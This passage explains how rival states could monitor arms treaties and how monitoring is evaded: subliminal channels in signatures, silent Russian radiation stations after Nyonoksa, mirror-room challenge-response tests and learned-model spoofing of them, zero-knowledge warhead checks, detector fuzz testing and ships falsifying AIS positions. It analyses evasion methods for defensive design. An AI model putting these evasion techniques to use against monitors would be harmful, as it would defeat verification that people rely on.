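where *p* is a public prime number and "mod" means that only the remainder after division counts. The signature consists of *x* and *y*. Anyone who knows *u* can work out *k*, and a monitor that built the device would know *u*. The device can therefore use a hidden message as *k*, which will look random to everyone else. The hidden message can be as long as the open one, and it uses up none of the authentication bits.

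The United States never used the plan. One remedy for the hidden channel is a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature per message, so there are no alternative signatures for the device to select from. Some versions of RSA, a widely used scheme, have this property. A host therefore has to examine the mathematics of a monitor's device as well as its wiring.

### Five silent stations

On 8 August 2019 an explosion near the Russian village of Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company. Radiation levels rose briefly in a nearby city. American analysts suspected that Russia had been working on a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

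Russia had seven stations that tested the air for radioactive particles as part of the test-ban network. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) funds such stations, but Russia's Defence Ministry runs those in Russia, according to Bushuev and Lasica's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (2019). A timeline by Krzyzaniak (2019) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* shows that the two closest to the accident, at Dubna and Kirov, went offline on 10 August 2019. Three more had stopped transmitting by 13 August, but two of them had resumed by 20 August and begun sending the missing data.

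*Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that Russian officials first told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov then said that sending data was voluntary and that weapons development was outside the CTBTO's mandate. A CTBTO spokesperson confirmed to ABC News that sharing data was "not binding", partly because the treaty was not in force. But a right to withhold data does not explain a network fault, and the change of argument made the first explanation less convincing.

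Other evidence supported the innocent explanation. The CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, praised the "excellent cooperation and support" of the Russian station operators, according to The Moscow Times' *Some Russian radiation sensors back online after rocket explosion, monitor says* (2019). But the operators may have been sincere even if a superior had ordered the shutdown.

Pollack (2019), in *Guest Post*, reports a calculation by the physicist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to fail independently within days of each other. This makes five separate faults implausible but doesn't rule out a shared one. For example, if each of seven stations were down 5 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons, at least five would be down together only about 0.0006 per cent of the time. But if all seven shared a communications link that failed on one day in 200, they would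 all be down together 0.5 per cent of the time. The outages came soon after a nuclear accident, which is better evidence against a shared fault but doesn't prove that Russia shut the stations down.

Pollack suggests that Russia may have wanted to avoid embarrassment or hide the engine's design. But on 26 August, Russia's weather agency named four radioactive isotopes it had detected after the explosion. The isotopes showed that nuclear fission had taken place but revealed little about the engine.

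Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control researcher, argued that the international network was too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding data, according to a Reuters report in The Fiji Times. His argument is more convincing for a nuclear test, which seismometers around the world also detect, than for a small leak. A Norwegian station near the border picked up radioactive iodine after the Nyonoksa accident, but it detects such iodine six to eight times a year, and the Norwegian authorities could not tell whether the accident was the source.

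### What to do about missing data

A treaty that penalised every gap in the data would penalise hosts for storms and power cuts. But if it ignored gaps, hosts could switch off a sensor whenever they wanted to hide something. Suppose Eastland and Westland agree that each camera may be out of action for 5 per cent of the year, or about 18 days. Random faults would give Eastland little help in hiding missiles. But if it could choose when the outages happened, it could use those 18 days to load 36 missiles, at 12 hours each, without the camera recording any of them. The treaty therefore needs to limit the length and timing of outages as well as their total.

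The two states could agree that an outage of more than 48 hours gives the monitoring state the right to visit, or to put a temporary sensor beside the broken one. Eastland would then not have to prove that a real fault was honest, and it would gain less from faking one. Westland would have to accept the same visits, so both would have an incentive to keep the rule reasonable.

Sensors should also store signed data for later delivery, so that the monitor still receives it, though late, if only the communications link has failed. Stored data would not help if the sensor itself had stopped, and some physical traces fade quickly. Strontium-91, one of the isotopes detected after the Nyonoksa explosion, loses half its radioactivity in less than ten hours, so a sample taken three days late would contain about half a per cent of the original amount.

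Until the data arrive, the monitor should record the period as unobserved. Assuming nothing happened would reward the host for the outage, while counting the outage as a violation would assume what the monitor is trying to find out. Westland could search its satellite images from those days more closely and track whether Eastland's outages tend to coincide with other suspicious activity.

### Sensors that have to last for decades

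A sensor's software is a good place to hide a switch that changes its readings, so specialists have long advised keeping the code simple and proving mathematically that it works as intended. Such proofs used to be very slow to produce, and the one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its Claude model had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

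Such proofs suit rivals well because each side can run the proof checker on its own computer, without having to trust the other side or the AI that wrote the proofs. But a proof covers only the property it states. One of Anthropic's proofs, for example, shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. Westland and Eastland would need to prove other properties, such as that the camera sends only signed pictures. They would also need to know that the camera at the gate was running the software they had checked, on a chip without hidden functions.

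Kütt and Glaser tried to reduce the risk of a hidden switch in the chip by using a very old one. They built an information barrier based on an Apple IIe computer from the early 1980s, whose 6502 processor has only 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern chip. Enthusiasts have mapped the whole circuit, and its designers in the 1970s are very unlikely to have planted a switch to defeat a warhead detector that nobody had yet imagined. The device could detect subtle differences between radiation sources in two to three minutes. Their argument is persuasive for genuine old chips, but inspectors would still have to check that nobody had put a modern chip inside an old casing. The device also needed newly made circuit boards to connect the detector.

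Cryptography can also fail without any change to the sensor. According to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026), one of these weaknesses gets around older protections on digital signatures. In late November, American officials urged a faster move to newer methods because of unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

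The newer methods carry risks too. In the same week, Anthropic published an attack on some of the mathematical problems behind lattice cryptography, the basis of several schemes meant to withstand quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack does not break the American standards but is likely to improve. One of those standards, the signature scheme ML-DSA, allows many valid signatures for the same message. If Westland and Eastland replaced RSA with it, they could reopen the kind of hidden channel that Simmons found.

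If someone breaks the camera's signature scheme fifteen years after Westland installed it, Eastland could forge pictures without touching the seal. Westland would still have the pictures it received before then, but it could no longer rely on new ones. Replacing the software would mean opening the camera or letting it accept updates, and either would give both sides another chance to cheat. The camera could sign each picture with two unrelated schemes from the start, so that Eastland would have to break both. Or the two states could agree to replace the whole camera every few years and repeat the examination with both sides present.

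## How can a monitor tell a live scene from a recording or a copy?

Suppose Eastland keeps spare warheads in a bunker and has promised to leave them there. It will not let Westland's inspectors come and go, so Westland asks for a camera. Because Eastland runs the building, it could film the full bunker for a month, remove the warheads and play the film, or a computer-generated scene, on a screen in front of the lens. As with the photograph of the empty road, the camera's signatures would all be valid.

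Westland can make an old recording useless by asking for something unpredictable, such as a guard holding up a card with a number that Westland has just drawn at random. In this kind of test, called challenge and response, the monitor sends an unpredictable query that only the genuine, unchanged object or device can answer correctly. The card is a weak challenge because it changes only a small part of the picture, and Eastland could paste a guard with the right card into the old film. A better challenge would change the whole answer in a way that depends on everything in the room.

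### Twenty mirrors in a steel container

In *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (2023), Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues built a challenge of this kind with radio waves. They designed it with stored warheads in mind, because about 70 per cent of the world's nuclear warheads are not deployed and no treaty has covered these. In a steel container 6 metres long, they placed empty steel drums, two antennas and 20 small aluminium mirrors on motors. Waves from one antenna bounce off the walls, drums and mirrors before they reach the other, so the strength of the signal depends on where everything is. The team measured the signal at 100 frequencies between 3 and 9 gigahertz. These 100 measurements are the container's fingerprint for one setting of the mirrors, and turning the mirrors changes the fingerprint.

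In the bunker, the method would work like this:

1. Westland's inspectors visit once and install the equipment, and the two sides seal the room.
2. The inspectors turn the mirrors to many random combinations of angles, record the fingerprint for each and take the list home. Eastland must not learn which combinations are on it.
3. Westland then sends Eastland one combination at a time. Eastland turns the mirrors, measures the fingerprint and has to return it within a short agreed time.
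4. Westland compares the answer with the one on its list, accepts it if the two are close enough, and never uses that combination again.

Westland has to send queries often, perhaps once a minute, so that Eastland has no time to remove something between them. Westland avoids using up the list by mixing in decoy queries, random combinations whose answers it does not know. Eastland cannot tell them from the real ones, so it has to answer them all correctly. If Westland checked one real answer an hour, it would need about 88,000 stored fingerprints for ten years. Each takes 0.4 seconds to measure, so the inspectors could collect them in about ten hours.

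Two fingerprints of the same setting never match exactly, because of noise and changes in temperature and humidity. Tobisch and colleagues measured the distance between two fingerprints *a* and *b* as

*d* = √[Σ(*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)²]

where the sum runs over the 100 frequencies. Over four weeks, repeated measurements of one setting stayed much closer together than measurements of different settings. Moving a single drum by about 1 millimetre was enough to push the distance more than three standard deviations above its usual value. Moving it by 7.5 millimetres had as much effect as taking it away. Eastland could not borrow a warhead and put it back roughly where it had been.

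Such a sensitive system would also react to innocent changes, such as warhead servicing or a settling floor, any of which would make the stored fingerprints useless. The test took place in a laboratory, so it does not show how much a real bunker would change over ten years.

Each of the 20 mirrors has 200 positions, which gives 200²⁰, or about 10⁴⁶, combinations. Many of these are too similar to tell apart, because a mirror has to turn about 44 degrees before the change reliably shows. That leaves about eight distinguishable positions per mirror and 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, challenges. Recording all of them would take Eastland about 15 billion years.

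### Learning to predict the room

Eastland would not need to record every answer if it could predict them. It controls the equipment between queries, so it can turn the mirrors itself, collect examples and train a model on them. Once the model is good enough, Eastland can empty the bunker and answer queries with the model's predictions.

Tobisch and colleagues tried this attack on their own container, with up to 1.28 million examples. A neural network did best, but with 16 to 20 mirrors and a million examples, its answers were still not close enough to pass. Its error fell steadily as the number of examples grew, and from that trend the team projected how many a cheat would need. For 16 mirrors, it would take about 3 million examples, which is about two weeks of continuous measurement. For 20 mirrors, it would take about 11 million, or about eight weeks.

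The team counted the room as broken once the model's average error fell below the threshold. Some answers would still fail, so a cheat who had to pass every hour for years would need a better model. But eight weeks is very short compared with an agreement meant to last for years, so 20 mirrors are too few. Tobisch and colleagues stress that a room could have more. Their two projections imply that the number of examples needed grows with roughly the sixth power of the number of mirrors. If so, 40 mirrors would require about 700 million examples, or almost nine years of continuous measurement. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from only two points, both of them projections.

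It also depends on how the cheat's model works. Tobisch and colleagues assume that better neural networks would reduce the number of examples only by a constant factor. Even so, a network that needed a tenth of the data would cut eight weeks to less than six days. A model with the physics of waves built in might do better still. *Experimentally realized physical-model-based wave control in metasurface-programmable complex media* (Sol, Prod'homme and colleagues, 2023) tests one in a metal cavity with four antennas and a panel of 68 small reflectors, each with two states. After 398 measurements, the model predicted the signal more accurately than a neural network trained on 40,000. The number of quantities it has to learn grows only with about the square of the number of elements, so doubling the number of mirrors might delay the cheat far less than the sixth-power trend suggests.

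The mirror room would be a harder target for this kind of model. Its mirrors are at least as large as the radio wavelength and scatter the waves differently at each angle, whereas the panel's reflectors only switch between two states. The room also has only two antennas, so the cheat gets less information from each measurement. In *Experimental Multiport-Network Parameter Estimation and Optimization for Multi-Bit RIS*, del Hougne (2025) used a newer version of the physical model on eight elements with 64 states each and found it far less accurate with two antennas than with four. Neither team tried its model on rotating mirrors. Tobisch and colleagues have published their measurements, so others could test such a model on their room.

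Eastland might instead try to calculate the answers from a plan of the room. In 2023 Tobisch and colleagues estimated that an exact simulation would involve about a trillion unknowns, a thousand times more than the largest simulations on supercomputers. Eastland would have only seconds to finish it. Learned simulators have since become very fast. *Point2Radio* (Wen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) takes milliseconds to predict signal strength in a room new to its model, with an average error of 0.87 decibels, or about 22 per cent in power. *Differentiable Ray Tracing with Gaussians for Unified Radio Propagation Simulation* (Vaara, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) simulates radio waves in scenes that software has reconstructed from images alone. The most recent of these systems, *RadioWorld* (2026), works from the geometry of a scene and the set-up of its antennas.

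The need for speed therefore no longer gives much protection, but the need for accuracy still does. In the steel container, the signal changes noticeably when the frequency shifts by about 1 megahertz, and an object 1 millimetre out of place spoils the fingerprint. Eastland's plan of the room would have to be accurate to within a millimetre or better. The inspectors could make such a plan harder to produce by crumpling sheets of aluminium foil and leaving them inside just before the room closes. A model trained on measurements from the room itself is the greater danger, because it learns the foil's effect without anyone having to describe the foil's shape.

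A cheat could also try to fool the antennas. Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, showed that learned models can help forge radio measurements in ordinary rooms. They recommend closed enclosures, secret settings, more channels and less noise. A closed room keeps outsiders away from the antennas, but it may not stop the likely cheat in this case, who owns the room.

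Secret settings are more useful for a monitor's own instruments. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, put a programmable reflecting panel inside a desktop computer to detect needles 0.3 millimetres thick. They assumed an attacker who knew everything about the enclosure except the panel's current setting, so the protection came from keeping that setting secret. When the measurements covered a wide enough band of frequencies, such an attacker could hide fewer than one needle in ten. Westland could use this in a sealed detector, but in the bunker it has to tell Eastland each setting so that Eastland can apply it. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues leave open whether signals from such a panel are unpredictable enough for remote inspection.

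Nobody has yet shown that a cheat could defeat the mirror room, but the published margin for 20 mirrors is only weeks, and it came from models that could already be beaten in similar settings. A treaty should not rely on the mirror room until outsiders have attacked a larger version with the best current methods.

### Comparing warheads without seeing them

An undisturbed fingerprint shows that the drums have not moved, but not that they contain warheads. Westland could check the contents with a radiation measurement, but a detailed one would reveal the warheads' design.

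A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing that a claim is true while revealing nothing else. Cryptographers developed the idea for mathematics, and Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston later proposed a physical version for warheads. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues demonstrated its main steps in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). Their method compares a suspect object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

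A beam of neutrons passes through the object and reaches a row of detectors behind it. The detectors contain a material in which neutrons produce visible bubbles, so they need no electronics. Thick or dense parts of the warhead stop more neutrons, and the pattern of bubbles would normally give away its structure. Eastland therefore prepares the detectors in private by putting some bubbles into them beforehand. If a genuine warhead would add *N*ᵢ bubbles to detector *i*, Eastland starts that detector with

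*N*max − *N*ᵢ

bubbles, where *N*max is a total that both sides have agreed on.

Suppose that total is 1,200. A genuine warhead adds 700 bubbles at one position, where the detector starts with 500, and 300 at another, where it starts with 900. Westland's inspector sees about 1,200 at both. The counts vary randomly by about √1,200, or 35, at every position, because the sum of two such random counts behaves like a single count with the same total. The inspector could have predicted all this before the test, so she learns nothing about the design. If a hoax lets through enough neutrons to add 800 bubbles at the first position, the total is 1,300, which differs from the agreed number by nearly three times the usual variation.

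Eastland could get round this by preparing the detectors to suit the hoax. To stop it, Westland asks for two sets of detectors, which Eastland says are identical, and chooses at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the suspect object. If Eastland has prepared both sets honestly, the hoax fails. If it has prepared both for the hoax, the reference fails. Its best chance is to prepare one of each and hope that Westland matches them up correctly, which happens half the time. With new detectors and a new random choice each round, the chance of surviving *n* rounds is

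(1/2)ⁿ

or about one in a thousand after ten rounds and one in a million after twenty.

This assumes that a mismatch always shows. If a mismatch goes undetected with probability β, a cheat's chance of passing a round with two objects is 1/2 + β/2. For β = 0.1, that is 55 per cent for one round and about one in 400 for ten. Testing more objects together lowers the chance in each round. Philippe and colleagues calculate 19 per cent for ten objects with the same β. A mismatched detector also no longer hides the pattern, so cheating may show the inspector part of what Eastland wanted to keep secret.

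Philippe and colleagues tested the method on aluminium and steel cubes under a cover, not on uranium or plutonium. It clearly detected three of their four hoaxes, which were swapping the pattern from left to right, adding a steel cube and removing one. The fourth, replacing a steel cube with an aluminium one, gave a result that chance alone would produce 1.3 per cent of the time. The team suggested repeating the test or using a stricter criterion for changes this small.

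### The right shape and the wrong uranium

A carefully made fake warhead might have the right shape but contain depleted uranium, which is useless as a bomb's explosive core. To detect the fake, Westland has to distinguish isotopes, forms of the same element with different masses. Earlier equipment for this recorded detailed spectra with digital electronics, which are hard for either side to trust.

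Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, went further than Kütt and Glaser, whose device still ran software, by removing the digital electronics altogether. The new device has about 500 separate parts, such as resistors and transistors, and displays its count as a row of lights. Each side can X-ray the parts or take samples and destroy them. Only 15 parts handle the raw signal that might contain secrets.

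The method depends on timing, because faster neutrons reach the detector, about 2 metres away, before slower ones. Uranium-235, the isotope that makes uranium usable in weapons, strongly absorbs neutrons with an energy of 8.8 electronvolts, which arrive about 56 microseconds after the pulse. The device counts neutrons between 54 and 58 microseconds, and again between 95 and 105, where uranium absorbs little. The ratio of the first count rate to the second falls as the amount of uranium-235 rises. The second window prevents a host from substituting a material that blocks neutrons of every energy.

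The ratio was 0.372 ± 0.008 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 ± 0.016 for depleted uranium. The difference is six times the combined uncertainty, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The test was easy in one respect, because it compared uranium that was more than 90 per cent uranium-235 with uranium that contained almost none. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tested plutonium or hoaxes with a different shape. They used data from only the two days when the neutron source was stable, since its output varied by more than 15 per cent on other days.

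During both measurements, the beam passes through a uranium foil whose thickness only the host knows. The foil changes the ratio for the reference and the suspect object alike, so the inspector can compare them without learning how much uranium-235 either contains. This protection matters more as the number of measurements grows. An inspector can catch a hoax that looks right from only one side by turning both objects to random angles, but each new angle reveals a little more about them. Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026), in *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, analysed a related X-ray method in which each measurement gives a single number. They showed that a computer can reconstruct the inside of a simple round object from a limited set of these numbers, even noisy ones, though their calculation left out the protective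 foil. A treaty that uses such methods would still have to limit how many measurements the monitor can take. With the bubble method, if the host is honest, the inspector learns nothing new however often she repeats the measurement.

The host can check the device by dismantling copies, as with the factory camera. In the version that Kowitt and colleagues suggest, the monitor supplies *n* copies, the host takes apart all but two, and the two sides use the remaining pair interchangeably. If the monitor had altered two copies out of ten, the chance that both survived would be

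2/[*n*(*n* − 1)]

or one in 45. A single altered copy would be more likely to survive, but its results might not agree with the other's.

### Testing a detector that has been away

Vavrek and colleagues turned their idea of testing detectors with unpredictable settings into a full procedure. Before handing over a radiation detector, Westland uses it to measure a small radioactive source many times, with different random settings each time, and keeps the settings secret. When the detector comes back, Westland repeats the same sequence and compares the results. The idea comes from fuzz testing, in which programmers feed random inputs to software to find bugs. The procedure tests the sensor, electronics and software together, including parts that an inspection of the main program would miss.

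Each measurement sorts gamma rays by energy into 1,024 channels. If channel *j* held *x*ⱼ gamma rays before and *y*ⱼ after, the test statistic, a form of chi-squared, is

χ²/ν = (1/1,024) × Σ (*x*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ)²/(*x*ⱼ + *y*ⱼ)

Because radioactive decay is random, two measurements always differ a little. The denominator is the squared difference that chance would typically produce, so an unchanged detector should score about 1. A score well above 1 means something has changed.

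The team took 100 readings of 30 seconds each. They used false clock times against the tampering timed for the hour of an inspection, and raised an alarm at any score over 2. The untouched detector never reached that level, and the tampered one exceeded it in 38 of 100 readings. They set the alarm at 4 for a second kind of tampering, which did not depend on the clock. The tampered detector exceeded that level in 70 of 100 readings, but the untouched one also did once, probably because it had just started up.

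These results are good partly because the random settings often triggered the tampering. The false times came from a three-hour period that included the hour when the tampering was active. If Westland had to search a whole year for one such hour, 100 random times would have only about a 1 per cent chance of hitting it. Other tampering might activate only when the detector identified uranium or plutonium, so a test with a harmless caesium source would never trigger it. Vavrek and colleagues suggest testing with samples of weapons material, which would be much more awkward to handle.

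Temperature also changes the detector's readings. The team took both sets of measurements in the same place within a few hours, and still had to raise the alarm level for the second test. A detector might give false alarms after a winter in Eastland. The method is less useful for a device that shows only "pass" or "fail", because it gives little output to compare.

Another weakness is that Westland cannot add new tests later, since it has no record of how the detector would have responded to them before the detector left. Li, Vavrek and Peisert (2026), in *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, therefore compared a tampered detector with a different one that had stayed in the laboratory. This worked even across manufacturers and with a detector dating from 1985 or earlier. But untouched detectors often scored between 3 and 15 against each other,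 so a simple alarm threshold would not work. The tampering became obvious only when the researchers plotted the scores against one of the settings. This tampering changed the count by about half, compared with a tenth in the earlier test of clock-based tampering, and a subtler change might be hidden by the ordinary differences between detectors.

### The first visit and the first warhead

Each of these tests compares a current object or measurement with one the monitor trusted earlier. If the earlier one was false, later tests will confirm the falsehood. For example, a bunker full of dummies can keep the same fingerprint for ten years, and a fake object will match a reference taken from the same kind of fake.

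Westland therefore needs at least one warhead that it has good reason to believe is real. Philippe et al. and Kowitt et al. both suggest taking it from a deployed missile. If the inspectors choose the missile, Eastland would have to put fakes on many of its missiles to have a good chance of fooling them, and that would weaken its own forces. With fakes on one missile in 20, the inspectors would still have a 95 per cent chance of picking a real warhead. Both sides would then have to watch the warhead all the way to the test site, because Eastland could otherwise swap it on the road.

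For the mirror room, the first visit has to be secret as well as honest. The inspectors collect their list inside Eastland's bunker, and a hidden sensor that recorded the mirrors' positions would reveal every combination on it. Eastland could then store the right answers in advance and guess the answers to the decoys, which Westland cannot check. A spy who copied the list in Westland years later could do the same damage. A list useful for ten years would be a much more valuable target than the inspection plans Iraq spied on.

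The completeness problem also remains, since the mirrors in one bunker cannot detect a second one.

A single visit may be easier to negotiate than regular inspections, especially if each side makes one on the same day. But the two states would need to agree in advance on when to repeat it. A leaking roof could spoil the fingerprint as thoroughly as a missing warhead, and Westland could not tell from outside which had happened.

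## How do ships falsify the positions they broadcast to one another?

Merchant ships monitor one another on a much larger scale than any arms treaty has attempted. They use the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to broadcast their identity, position, speed and course by radio to everyone nearby. A ship under way sends a message every 2 to 10 seconds and receives its neighbours' messages, which helps crews avoid collisions. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, requires AIS on passenger ships and on other vessels above 300 gross tons. Warships don't have to use it, though many do in busy waters.

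Anyone can collect the messages. An antenna on shore usually has a range of 60 miles at most, and satellites cover the open ocean. Companies and volunteers pool the messages into worldwide maps, which insurers, oil traders and governments use to track ships.

*Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) explains that the sender enters the ship's identity number and nothing in the message proves it is correct, so anyone with an AIS transmitter can claim to be any ship. The position is no more secure, because it normally comes from GPS, whose civilian signals usually have no authentication either. Digital signatures could show which transmitter sent a message, but a crew could still sign a false position.

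### Silence and false names

The simplest way for a ship to hide is to switch off its AIS. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) used AI to find vessels in satellite images of coastal waters from 2017 to 2021 and combined the results with the ships' own position data. Public tracking systems missed 72 to 76 per cent of industrial fishing vessels and 21 to 30 per cent of transport and energy vessel activity. The images covered about 15 per cent of the ocean, where more than three-quarters of industrial activity takes place, according to a news report carried by ICSF, a group that supports fishworkers.

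These figures measure how incomplete the public tracking data were. They don't show how many crews were hiding, because many fishing vessels are too small for the IMO's rule to apply and reception is poor in some waters.

Honest crews may also switch off AIS for safety. In the Strait of Hormuz this year, Iranian forces have attacked merchant ships and put particular pressure on those with AIS on, according to the Joint Maritime Information Center's advisory of 24 September 2026. The advisory gives two figures for daily transits, fewer than ten from independent tracking data and about 30 from the US Navy. The Navy counts only ships it assisted and the tracking data excludes those ships, so the difference between the figures does not show how many ships had AIS off.

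A tanker carrying sanctioned oil can attract less attention by sending a false signal than by going silent, because insurers and ports treat a long silence as a warning sign. Some tankers falsify their identity by using another ship's IMO number, which is supposed to stay with one hull for life. Lloyd's List Intelligence's *The Secret Lives of the Shadow Fleet* (2026) lists tankers that took the numbers of scrapped ships, working ships and even ships still under construction. Others swap identities at sea. FleetLeaks' *Putin's Shadow Fleet Maneuvers Emerge in British Isles Waters* (2026) describes a tanker and a fishing vessel that meet briefly and then sail on under each other's broadcast names.

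### Tankers in two places

Other tankers keep their names and falsify their positions. At least 14 tankers that the US Treasury sanctioned in December 2025 had broadcast false visits to the Iraqi port of Khor al Zubair earlier that year. Lloyd's List Intelligence judged that nearly half the voyages to the port in AIS data for the first half of 2025 were probably fake. Tankers commonly broadcast such tracks to hide that they are loading Iranian oil. Off Malaysia, where tankers transfer sanctioned oil to one another, the company found more than 50 a month falsifying their positions.

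A more coordinated case in the Black Sea came to light this autumn. Lloyd's List Intelligence and University College London found at least 12 sanctioned Russian tankers using identical devices to send false positions, according to *12 танкерів «тіньового флоту» РФ у Чорному морі синхронно підробляли AIS-координати* (2026), a Ukrainian news digest from h.ua. Six appeared in two places at once. On 27 August the tanker Pirop appeared to be both near the Bosphorus and about 800 kilometres away. The false positions lacked the small drift of a real ship, and all had frozen at 08:13 UTC.

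The tankers may have been hiding to avoid attack as well as sanctions, since Ukraine has been attacking Russian oil shipping with drones. The risk of a drone attack gives a crew a much stronger reason to falsify its position than the risk of a fine.

### Warships that were never there

In the tanker cases a real ship was sending a signal, but in 2021 analysts found tracks of warships that had apparently sent nothing. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* begins with nine Swedish naval vessels that seemed to be on manoeuvres on 4 and 5 February that year, though the Swedish Navy said they were not. The tracks looked normal on a map, but the full AIS messages contained a pattern absent from the ships' genuine messages.

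The analysts searched their worldwide database for the same pattern and found it in the tracks of nearly 100 naval vessels, almost all American or European, between August 2020 and July 2021. For 15 ships from seven countries, they found usable satellite images taken when the ship was supposedly in view. None of the ships was where the suspect track put it. One image that should have shown a 100-metre American survey ship instead showed two fishing trawlers, 35 and 27 metres long. As a control, the analysts checked the same ships at times when their AIS looked normal, and each time a ship was there.

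That is very good evidence for the 15. The only evidence for the other 80 or so is the pattern, though some of their tracks were implausible anyway. One showed an American destroyer four nautical miles inside Russian waters near Kaliningrad, with no reaction from Russia.

Supposedly, only shore stations had received the false messages, not satellites. One station in Gdynia, Poland, had apparently picked up a ship near Kiel, more than 300 miles away. Somebody had probably generated the tracks on a computer and fed them into the pooled data, as the organisers of a simulated sailing race had done earlier with imaginary yachts. The analysts could not establish who made the tracks or how they got into the data.

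On 18 and 19 June 2021, AIS maps showed the British destroyer HMS Defender sailing from Odessa to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while a live webcam showed it docked in Odessa. Four days later, the destroyer actually sailed through disputed waters off Crimea, and Russia claimed to have fired warning shots. If the ship had kept its AIS off that day, Britain would have found it harder to rebut a false track placing it closer to shore.

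### Honest ships with false positions

A crew can also broadcast a false position without knowing it. Jamming drowns out GPS signals, so the receiver can't calculate the ship's position. GPS spoofing replaces them with stronger counterfeit signals, so the receiver calculates a wrong position, which AIS then broadcasts.

Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, looked for spoofing in AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. Their software predicted each ship's next position from its speed and heading. It flagged a report if

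- the ship was more than 5 kilometres from the predicted position,
- it was moving faster than 60 knots, about twice the top speed of most large merchant ships, or
- it was on land.

The team counted a ship only if at least 70 per cent of its reports in half an hour were implausible. They then kept the areas where several ships sent implausible reports at the same time, because a strong transmitter affects all the ships around it, unlike a faulty receiver or a crew falsifying its position, which affects only one.

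This left 31 areas, of which 22 showed strong evidence of GPS spoofing. Other reports had already documented spoofing in 13 of the 22. In 22 busy ports with no known spoofing, the method typically flagged fewer than one ship in a thousand, so heavy traffic alone doesn't explain the results.

The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 after its GPS showed a false course, and it was stuck for more than five weeks. Raymaker and colleagues found that in January the broadcast positions of at least a dozen other ships had jumped onto false tracks in the same area, at the same latitude to five decimal places of a degree (about a metre). This warning was in the data months before the accident, but apparently nobody had looked for it.

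The problem has since grown. Harding (2026), in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*, reports that by November 2026 jamming was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day around the Strait of Hormuz, and shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation. Only about 138 ships a day passed through the strait in 2025, so the figure presumably includes many at anchor or elsewhere in the Gulf. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, describe interference far from any war, which prompted seven ships near Long Beach to make radio calls one night in January.

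Interference also gives a dishonest crew an excuse for broadcasting a false position. When the sanctioned tanker Hyperion seemed to be inland near Vladivostok, other ships on the same route had normal positions, so Raymaker and colleagues concluded that the Hyperion was falsifying its own. They put the number of sanctioned ships doing this at between 16 and 215, depending on whether they counted only sustained episodes or any implausible report. Comparing a ship with its neighbours would be much less useful inside a jammed area, where the neighbours' positions would be wrong too.

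### Catching a false position

Testing for impossible movement requires fewer resources than any other check, only the AIS data and some computing. It can cover every ship in the world, but it catches only careless falsification. Raymaker and colleagues could not detect a shift of less than 5 kilometres or an episode shorter than 30 minutes. To exclude moored transmitters, they also discarded ships that never moved more than half a kilometre, so they would have missed a tanker that claimed to be at anchor throughout. An analyst quoted by Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, said that sophisticated spoofing can look completely normal even to experts. The test can also mistake innocent glitches for spoofing. Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026), in *SeaSpoofFinder*, required several ships to jump together and still picked up gaps in the data and tracks that jumped back to port. They add that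 AIS data alone cannot establish who is responsible.

A satellite image is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on anything the ship transmits. The European Space Agency publishes radar images from its Sentinel-1 satellites, which reliably detect ships longer than 50 metres, though rough seas can interfere. It also publishes more detailed optical images, though cloud can obscure them. Both are free, so the main cost is the analysis. But even over Europe, Sentinel-1 passes only about every other day. A false track that lasts six hours has roughly a one in eight chance of coinciding with a pass, and a tanker sailing at 12 knots can cover more than 1,000 kilometres between passes. An image that shows no ship at the claimed position disproves the claim but does not reveal where the ship is, and radar images do not identify the ships they show.

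Radio direction finding locates a ship's transmitter from its signal, without relying on the position the ship broadcasts. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so several receivers with synchronised clocks can locate a signal's source by comparing its arrival times. This would expose a ship that broadcast a position far from its real one. But several receivers have to be in range at once, and Raymaker and colleagues note that the sea lacks the dense coverage that a similar method for aircraft relies on. The method also can't find a ship that has switched off its transmitter.

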